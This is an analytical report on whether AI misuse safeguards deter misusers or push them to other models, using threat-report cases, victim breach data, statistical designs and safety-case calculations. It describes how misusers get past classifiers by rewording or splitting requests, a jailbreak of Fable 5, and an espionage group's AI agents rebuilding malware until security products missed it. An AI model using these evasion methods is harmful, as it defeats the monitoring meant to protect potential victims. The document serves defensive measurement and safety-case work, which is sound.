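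Other developers may also have records of the parts of an operation that never took place on the service. The person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts used them to write at least 1,500 prompts for images. Claude can't make images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts probably went to other companies' models. A company that saw only the image requests might mistake this for displacement, but Claude had never done that part of the work.

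Sharing account details between services gives only a minimum for the number of misusers who moved, because some leave nothing to match. Someone who opens an account with a new email address, card and internet connection may not match any shared record, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no account.

### What an outside tip revealed

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce daily propaganda for a local radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from the people behind that project.

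Several things in the account might have attracted attention earlier. The user had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and also produced forged government documents. The user asked Claude to name real people as militants, hoping to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. But most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its classifiers had flagged any of the account's activity. The classifiers may have missed the misuse, or staff may have failed to follow up their flags adequately.

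Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic credits outside tips for two and its own detections or investigations for the other seven. To use tips as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate, Anthropic would also need to count the tips about operations it already knew of. The report doesn't mention any, so two in nine shouldn't be read as the share of operations that Anthropic misses.

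Journalists' tips are also more likely to concern operations that succeed. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six by how widely an operation has spread. The radio operation scored four, the highest of the eight. The other tip, from OpenAI, concerned political posts in Kenya that scored one because they never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. A journalist would have had little reason to notice those posts, but OpenAI had already seen the person behind them on its own service. Neither kind of tip is likely to reveal someone who privately asks a downloaded model about pathogens.

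### What victims can report

Victims' records of break-ins don't depend on an AI company's classifier. Break-ins should fall if a safeguard deters intruders, but continue if the intruders only switch to another model.

The effect is hard to detect among everything else that causes break-ins. Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Suppose intruders relied on one developer's model in 2% of them, and a new safeguard deterred half of those intruders. The total would fall by about 220, or 1%, which an ordinary change in the number of organisations supplying data could easily hide. Victims rarely know which model an intruder used, so they can't pick out the relevant 2% either.

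The report's section on AI uses data from a developer. TechTarget says Verizon worked with Anthropic on the section, and the personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev says it analyses 793 people or groups who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and against whom Anthropic took action. Guru and colleagues say that some results from their study of 832 banned accounts went into the report. Citing Verizon as independent support for that study would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. The section reports that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, but this figure describes what these Claude users asked for, which may differ from what victims experienced.

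Verizon's victim data show a change in how intruders get in. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Verizon says AI is speeding up such attacks. But the share could also have risen because companies got better at protecting passwords, and a report based on 2025 data can't measure the effect of safeguards introduced in 2026.

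Victim data become more useful when investigators can match an attack to a known group. In July 2026 Microsoft described attacks that used hotel Wi-Fi to send guests to malware. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group was using the same method, with Claude involved at every stage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Security companies could measure how quickly new versions appear now that Anthropic has disrupted the group's use of Claude. If they appear as quickly as before, the group has probably found another model that can do the same work. If they take much longer, the group has lost some capability even if it hasn't stopped.

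### Scans and download counts

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that can answer requests over a network. If a user leaves their Ollama server open to the internet, anyone can list the models installed on it. A scanner can check every public internet address for these servers and count those that offer a model with its refusals removed.

The scanner can't detect servers behind a firewall, which probably include those of most careful criminals. It may count one server twice if its address changes, or miss a model that somebody has renamed. A misuser can also send requests to a stranger's open server, which would be displacement but wouldn't change the number of servers.

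Download counts include people who keep their machines private, but one download may serve thousands of users or none. An automated system that fetches a model every day adds 30 downloads a month. To study a particular safeguard's effect, an analyst needs weekly counts and something to compare them with. If downloads of a version without refusals rise by 40% in the month after a safeguard appears, and those of the original model rise by 35%, most of the first increase probably reflects growing interest in the model overall.

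### Designs that can show cause

The simplest design is a before-and-after series. The analyst fits a trend to a rival's weekly counts of confirmed misuse from a period before a classifier change, such as the year before, then extends the trend and checks whether the later counts exceed it. Vu and colleagues used this method to study attacks after police seized booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks.

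The counts must come from a source other than the classifier that changed, so Anthropic couldn't have used its own biology flags to study its August 2026 update. A rival's count avoids this problem, but it would also reflect other events that month, such as a competitor's new release.

Introducing the classifier region by region helps distinguish displaced misuse from the effect of a new release. The developer turns on the classifier in one region in March, a second in May and a third in July, preferably in random order. A rival reports its misuse cases by region, and the analyst checks whether they rise first where the classifier started first. A new release that reached every region at once wouldn't produce that pattern.

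An analyst should compare each region only with regions that are still waiting. Suppose that in July, cases on the developer's own service fall by 100 in the third region and by another 50 in the first, where misusers are still leaving. Using the first region as the comparison would give an estimated effect of 50 instead of 100.

Misusers may also move between regions by using a VPN. If 100 harmful requests move from the first region to the second, the difference between the two changes by 200, which makes the classifier look very effective although the total hasn't changed. The same can happen if the developer introduces the classifier one product at a time and people switch from its app to its API.

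The third design uses kinds of misuse that the classifier doesn't cover. If a new classifier detects only malware, the trend in romance scams can show how much misuse was growing anyway. This works when the developer has to protect everyone at once and so has no waiting region to compare against.

### A worked example

Both of the last two designs usually rely on a calculation called difference-in-differences:

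effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the count for the group the change should affect, C is the count for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. The change in C is the estimate of how T would have changed anyway.

Suppose a developer introduces a stricter malware safeguard and a rival changes nothing. Both companies also count romance scams, which the safeguard doesn't cover.

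| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's true flags, malware | 1,600 | 800 | −800 |
| Developer's true flags, scams | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Rival's confirmed cases, malware | 500 | 850 | +350 |
| Rival's confirmed cases, scams | 500 | 550 | +50 |

The effect is −800 − 0 = −800 on the developer's flags and 350 − 50 = 300 on the rival's cases. The ratio of the two, 300/800 or 37.5%, resembles a weighted displacement quotient, but it doesn't measure the share of all missing misuse that moved to the rival, because both figures count only detected cases. If the developer's recall stayed at 0.8, the 800 missing flags represent 1,000 harmful requests. If the rival catches and confirms half of the misuse on its service, its extra 300 cases represent 600 harmful requests. On those assumptions, 60% of the missing misuse moved to the rival, and the other 400 requests either stopped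 or went somewhere that neither company can see.

Other assumptions fit the same counts equally well.

| What happened to recall | Fall in the developer's harmful requests | Requests that moved to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Developer steady at 0.8, rival steady at 0.5 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Developer steady at 0.8, rival steady at 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer steady at 0.8, rival rose from 0.5 to 0.77 | 1,000 | 0 |
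| Developer fell from 0.8 to 0.4, rival steady at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, no misusers moved to the rival. Ordinary growth of 10% took the rival's harmful malware requests from 1,000 to 1,100, and a better detector caught about 850 of them. In the last row, misusers learned to get past the developer's classifier, so the extra cases at the rival must have some other cause.

The most important assumption is therefore that the rival's detection didn't change, including its classifier, its rules and the number of people who review its flags. A company that doubles its reviewers may confirm many more cases from the same traffic. The rival could check by running one fixed classifier over stored samples from both periods.

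Sharing intelligence can make this assumption false. If the developer sends the rival a list of banned accounts, the rival will find more misuse because it knows where to look. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation this way, so that extra case isn't evidence that the person behind it had recently arrived. For this kind of study, the rival should exclude cases that began with a tip from the developer, or count them separately.

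The calculation also assumes that malware and scams at the rival would have grown similarly without the new safeguard. The analyst can check whether they grew similarly in earlier months. If the two categories differ greatly in size, percentages work better than counts. For example, if scams grew by 10%, from 5,000 to 5,500, subtracting their increase from malware's would give 350 − 500 = −150, which would wrongly suggest that malware had left the rival.

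The safeguard must also not affect the comparison group. If the people who moved also sent the 50 extra scams, subtracting those scams undercounts the move, and the correct figure is 350. No other relevant event can have happened at the same time, and misusers must not have learned of the safeguard in advance and moved early.

The 95% margin around 300 is also about ±96 if the rival's cases are independent, but about ±430 if they come in campaigns of 20. With the wider margin, the data can't rule out that nobody moved.

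### Grok's image editing

In January 2026 the social network X restricted image editing by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real people from ordinary photographs. X first limited image generation and editing through Grok to paying subscribers. The following week it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

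This is a promising natural experiment. Many of the requests were public replies to other people's posts, so outsiders could count them without the company's help. Other kinds of edit, such as changing the background of a holiday photo, could serve as the comparison. The two stages resemble a staggered introduction, since subscribers kept the feature for a few days after everyone else lost it. But a misuser could have bought a subscription between the stages or switched to Grok's separate app, and a count of public posts on X would have missed anyone who switched.

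Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many of these users went to other tools. To make one, researchers would need daily counts, from at least several weeks before the restriction, of the following:

- sexualised edits on X and in the separate Grok app, as judged by one fixed classifier
- visits to and payments on websites that make fake nude pictures
- downloads of image models that people use for this purpose
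- requests on forums where people make such pictures for others, and the prices they charge

A rise on the websites just after the restriction would suggest displacement. But the rise might begin before the restriction, as it did on one of the deepfake websites described earlier, because the restriction of Grok followed a public outcry and some users may have looked for alternatives before they needed them.

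### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, lasted from 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two models after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The classifier that Anthropic added for Fable 5's return blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't cover jailbreaks in general.

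A strong alternative appeared almost immediately. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open model, one day after the suspension. One analyst told Shen that a rally in Zhipu's shares showed that the market had recognized the opportunity. But the rally reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that any users switched to GLM-5.2.

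Figures on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. The figures measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. In *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, the Chinese business journalist 宋 (2026) compared use from 22 to 28 June with use the week before.

| | Tokens, 22 to 28 June | Change from the week before |
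|---|---|---|
| All models | 46.7 trillion | About the same |
| Chinese models in the ranking | 20.39 trillion | +8.4% |
| American models in the ranking | 4.25 trillion | −26.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.11 trillion | +66% |

Fable 5 was already unavailable in both weeks, so the apparent shift of users from American models to GLM-5.2 doesn't show how they responded to losing access to it. The national totals also cover only models in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped out of the ranking in the second week, which removed all its tokens from the American total even if most of its users stayed. GLM-5.2 entered at seventh place, and its 2.11 trillion tokens were more than the whole rise in the Chinese total, about 1.6 trillion.

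The suspension is also unlikely to be the main cause given the longer trend. Chinese models had already been ahead for nine weeks, so their lead began well before 12 June. The share of requests going to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen from 72% to 33% in a year, and 宋 links the shift to developers' concern about cost and speed on simple tasks. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models were still ahead in late November, almost five months after Fable 5 came back.

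GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway because it was new. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI, around the same time, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and those who had could switch to Anthropic's other models.

These figures don't separate misusers from other users, and there may have been few misusers of Fable 5 to displace. Anthropic says only one misuse case in its September report, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but the report covers only cases Anthropic found and chose to describe. Misusers would also have lost little by switching to another model for the technique that caused the suspension. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and several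 found the same software flaws. Every model tested could show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable 5 had produced exploit code.

The episode therefore provides no measurement of whether misusers moved, and only ambiguous evidence about whether users in general did. OpenRouter may be better placed than Anthropic or Zhipu to measure such movement, because a customer can use both companies' models through one OpenRouter account. It could compare accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that used only other Claude models. If the suspension moved people to GLM-5.2, the first group's use of it should have risen more than the second group's after 12 June, and the gap should have partly closed after Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

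To measure misuse, someone would then have to run the same classifier on both groups' requests from before and after the suspension, across every model they used. OpenRouter could do this only for requests it had stored, and it would still miss anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it privately.

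## What a falling flag rate can support in a safety case

Once a developer has measured its classifier's recall and looked elsewhere for missing misusers, it has to decide what the results justify. It may want to show a regulator that its model is safe enough to keep selling, or to spend less on reviewing flags. A safety case has to give evidence for each claim behind such a decision, and a falling flag rate supports few of the important claims.

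### Measuring effort and turning it into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case for an imaginary developer trying to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The case considers misuse by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

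The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers, in any wording and any order, and they may search the internet or buy jailbreaks. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Bans would keep interrupting this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

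The developer then turns effort into risk:

risk = aD ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds, and w(t) is the distribution of how long novices will keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the assistant's uplift.

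Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

p_post(n/Q + E(n)) = p_pre(n/Q)

A novice using the assistant without safeguards makes Q requests a day, so n requests take n/Q days. Getting the same n requests past the safeguards takes E(n) more days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success E(n) days later.

All the figures below are invented. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and that for each day of useful work, people need two more days to get past the safeguards. The work then takes three times as long, so in 90 days with the safeguarded assistant they get done what would have taken 30 days without safeguards.

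| Days the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | With it, no safeguards | With it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 | 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.035 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.375 successes a year to 0.025, or from three every eight years to one every 40. Nearly half this reduction comes from the 16 novices who run out of patience.

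Clymer and colleagues have the testers continue after the assistant's release, because far more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to cross the threshold because attempts at misuse take time, so responding within a month was fast enough. But they chose the month arbitrarily, and they describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The approach also doesn't suit harms that a misuser could cause with a handful of answers.

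### Which claims a flag rate bears on

Clymer and colleagues do not include flag counts in the evidence they list. The table lists their main claims and what a falling flag rate could add to each.

| Claim | What a falling flag rate adds |
|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along the route studied | Nothing |
| The test requests resemble what misusers would ask | Little, since flags show only the requests the classifier recognises |
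| The testers are better at getting past safeguards than novices are | Nothing |
| The estimated time cost of a ban is not too high | Nothing, unless the developer also links returning accounts |
| The model's estimate of current risk is not too low | Weak evidence about the number of attempts |
| The developer will correct a rising risk within a month | Nothing, though a sudden change could prompt an earlier check |
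| The safeguards will stay in place | A warning if flags drop to nearly zero because a classifier is off |

An unexplained fall in flags is a reason to measure E(n) again before changing a, the number of attempts. Suppose a developer's flags halved and it halved a in response, which would halve the uplift in the example to 0.0125 successes a year. If flags had fallen because novices had found a wording that always gets through, E(n) would be close to zero and the true uplift would be 0.375 successes a year, thirty times the figure in the safety case.

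Deterrence in this model also differs from deterrence as defined here. The model fixes the number of attempts and assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A safeguard can make novices give up before they succeed, but it can't stop them from starting. This probably makes the estimate too high, which is the safer error in a safety case.

The alternatives appear only in the first success column, which describes what novices can do without the assistant. If a new open-weight model helps them, the values in that column rise and the assistant's uplift shrinks, even though the assistant hasn't changed and the world has become more dangerous. The risk model doesn't account for someone who gets half the answers from the assistant and half from a downloaded model.

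Real safety cases are less developed than this example. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star". For misuse, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists arguments a developer could make. One is that misusers can't get dangerous help because the model resists jailbreaks, and another is that monitoring catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Flags bear most directly on the monitoring argument, but it also needs figures for recall and for how much help misusers obtain before anyone catches them.

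### What each explanation predicts

The measurements from earlier sections are most useful together, because each explanation for a fall in flags predicts a different combination of results. "Overlap" below means the share of cases found by an independent detector that the classifier had also flagged.

| Misuse was… | Flagged requests | Missed misuse found in audits | Overlap | Campaigns found | Incidents outside the service |
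|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterred | Fall | Falls in proportion | Steady | Fall | Fall |
| Displaced | Fall | Falls in proportion | Steady | Fall | Continue, with other models or methods |
| Returned through other accounts | Dip, then recover | Dips, then recovers | Steady | Steady if the developer links the accounts | Continue |
| Split into harmless-looking requests | Fall | Falls if reviewers judge single requests, rises if they judge linked accounts | Falls only if the second detector reads requests together | Steady or higher with a stateful monitor | Continue |
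| Reworded to pass the classifier | Fall | Rises | Falls, unless the rewording fools both detectors | Steady if investigators have other leads | Continue |

Deterred and displaced misuse differ only in the last column, which has the poorest data. Split misuse is nearly as hard to distinguish from deterred misuse. If the reviewers and the second detector both judge requests one at a time, the campaign count is the only measure on the service itself that could separate the two.

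These predictions apply when the fall in flags has a single cause. If half the misusers who are no longer flagged gave up and the other half learned to reword their requests, the amount of missed misuse found in the audit could stay flat, which matches no row of the table.

### One audit, three worlds

A developer can quantify this comparison with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. In this example, the three worlds from the beginning, in which misuse was deterred (A), displaced (B) or undetected (C), each have an initial probability of one-third.

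Reviewers read 100,000 unflagged requests and find three harmful ones. They would find two on average in worlds A and B, and 12 in world C. If the average is λ, the chance of finding exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With k = 3, this is about 0.180 in worlds A and B and 0.0018 in world C. The updated probability of world C is then:

0.0018 / (0.180 + 0.180 + 0.0018) ≈ 0.005

The probability of world C drops from 33% to about 0.5%. Worlds A and B each rise to just under 50%, and more audits of this kind will not distinguish between them. Even a developer that began 90% sure of world C, with the rest split equally between A and B, would end at about 8%.

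The result depends much more on what the reviewers could recognise. In the calculation, world C contains only misuse that a reviewer would identify from a single request. Suppose half of its initial probability belongs to a version in which misusers split up their work. The reviewers would find about two harmful requests in that version, as in worlds A and B. After the same audit, the probability of undetected misuse would still be about 20%, almost all of it from the split version. The reviewers would have to read linked accounts to lower that probability.

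The developer needs outside evidence to judge whether deterrence or displacement better explains the fall in flags. Suppose the two start out about equally likely, and a rival's records show a rise in detected misuse that is four times as likely under displacement as under deterrence. The probability of displacement then rises to about 80%, and that of deterrence falls to about 20%. The factor of four is hard to estimate because it depends on whether the rival's own detection changed.

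### Whether displaced misuse counts

Suppose the developer becomes confident that it is in world B. People disagree about whether that is good news because they disagree about what a developer should be responsible for.

On one view, a developer should count only the risk that its own model adds. If misusers have moved to an equally capable open-weight model, the developer's model adds nothing to what they could already do. Blocking them then achieves nothing, but the classifier still refuses chemists with legitimate requests. These refusals may also drive customers to less careful companies, and the developer would then lose some of its influence over how the industry behaves.

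On the other view, total harm is what matters to the people who suffer it. If an open-weight model in the novice example matches the unsafeguarded assistant, expected successes rise from 0.06 a year to 0.41, while the developer's uplift falls to zero. A safety case that reported only uplift would show an improvement.

Counting total harm also includes effects that the first view easily misses. Misusers who move to another model can lose capability, as an intruder would if they had to use Kimi K3 instead. Their activity can also become harder to detect, since no classifier would have flagged the chikungunya research if the researchers had used only downloaded models.

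Both sides should want to keep the safeguard if the alternative is weaker, because removing it would add risk. They disagree only when the alternative is about as good. Whether it is as good needs to be tested on the task in question.

Counting only added risk has a serious flaw when two companies sell equally good models. Each can point to the other and say that its own safeguards make no difference. With the same invented figures, both would report zero uplift while novices succeeded 0.41 times a year. If both companies kept their safeguards, that rate would fall to 0.06. The argument for counting only added risk is stronger when the alternative is an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

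A safety case should therefore give both figures. Added risk is a reasonable guide to whether a particular safeguard justifies the burden it places on innocent users, but it doesn't support a claim that misuse has fallen.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic changed its position on pausing in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that the overall risk depends on every leading developer, and that if the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

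Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" describes the risks from downloaded weights well, but not those from a rival's system if the rival could add a classifier next week.

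Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the total risk, but only under conditions. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the Board and the LTBT, a trust that oversees the company, must give "explicit approval of the Risk Report". Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the total.

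In its plan for known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", whatever its rivals do. That commitment would still hold if the flag rate fell or if a rival released an unguarded open-weight model.

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Because the limit applies to overall risk, OpenAI couldn't rely on marginal risk alone.

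Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, meaning how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. The objection applies to flag rates because a company that hasn't set this level can, without breaking any rule, accept a falling flag rate as evidence that its safeguards work.

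The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify the company's new model.

Both companies also measure some capabilities against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous capability still counts when competitors' models have it too. In the novice example, the safeguarded assistant's uplift over a fixed baseline would stay at 0.025 however good the downloadable models became. The same method would suit a safety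 case for safeguards, alongside a second calculation that accounts for current alternatives.

### When to relax and when to investigate

A low level of misuse justifies weakening a safeguard only if misuse would stay low without it, or if the remaining misuse would do little harm. In world A, misuse has fallen because the safeguard keeps misusers away, and some of them would return if the developer removed it. Those who left in world B might return too.

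Before relaxing a safeguard, a developer should therefore have all of the following:

1. A dated record showing that no change in thresholds, classifiers, rules or traffic explains the fall.
2. An audit, covering both single requests and linked accounts, that puts the upper limit on missed misuse below its level before the fall.
3. A steady overlap with an independent detector, and steady results from newly written planted requests.
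4. New tests showing that misusers would still need about as much time to get past the safeguards that remain.
5. Outside evidence of where the misusers went, with the added risk and the total harm reported separately.

An audit that finds three missed requests in 100,000 nearly rules out world C but fails the second condition, because its 95% upper limit is about 775 missed requests on the whole service, compared with 400 before the fall. If reviewers read 300,000 requests and found six, the limit would be about 395, which just meets the condition. Sampling suspicious requests more heavily could achieve the same with far less reading, provided the missed requests aren't concentrated among those with low scores.

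Even then, the developer should relax the safeguard in stages. For minor abuse such as spam, it could raise the flagging threshold for a random tenth of accounts and use a separate detector to see whether harmful requests increase in that group. This would test almost directly whether the safeguard was deterring anyone, though misusers might take weeks to notice the change. Running this test on weapons-related requests would be reckless, so the developer should keep that safeguard and work on reducing false positives instead.

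A developer needs less evidence to assign fewer people to flag review, as long as it reassigns the others rather than dismissing them. A fall from 2,600 flags to 1,800 frees the time that reviewers spent on 800 flags. Meeting the first three conditions would justify making the reduction permanent. Until then, the freed reviewers are the obvious people to carry out the audit.

An investigation should need much less. Any one of these signs would be enough to start one on the example service:

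| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Flags fall by 10% or more with no recorded cause | Any of the five explanations, since chance would typically move 2,600 independent flags by about 2% |
| Flags drop to nearly zero on one product | The classifier is off, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms |
| An audit finds six or more missed requests in 100,000 | Misusers have learned what the classifier lets through |
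| Overlap falls from 80 in 100 to below 70 | Recall has fallen on real misuse |
| A tip reveals a campaign that the classifier never flagged | Misusers have split or reworded their requests |
| A much stronger open-weight model appears | People who had given up may resume elsewhere, so the figures for alternatives are out of date |

The thresholds in the table fit this service's traffic, and a smaller service would need wider ones. The deadline for acting should depend on the harm. Clymer and colleagues allow a month, which makes sense for attempts that take months, but if a single answer could do serious damage, the developer should restrict access first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, and any of the first five signs could count as such evidence.
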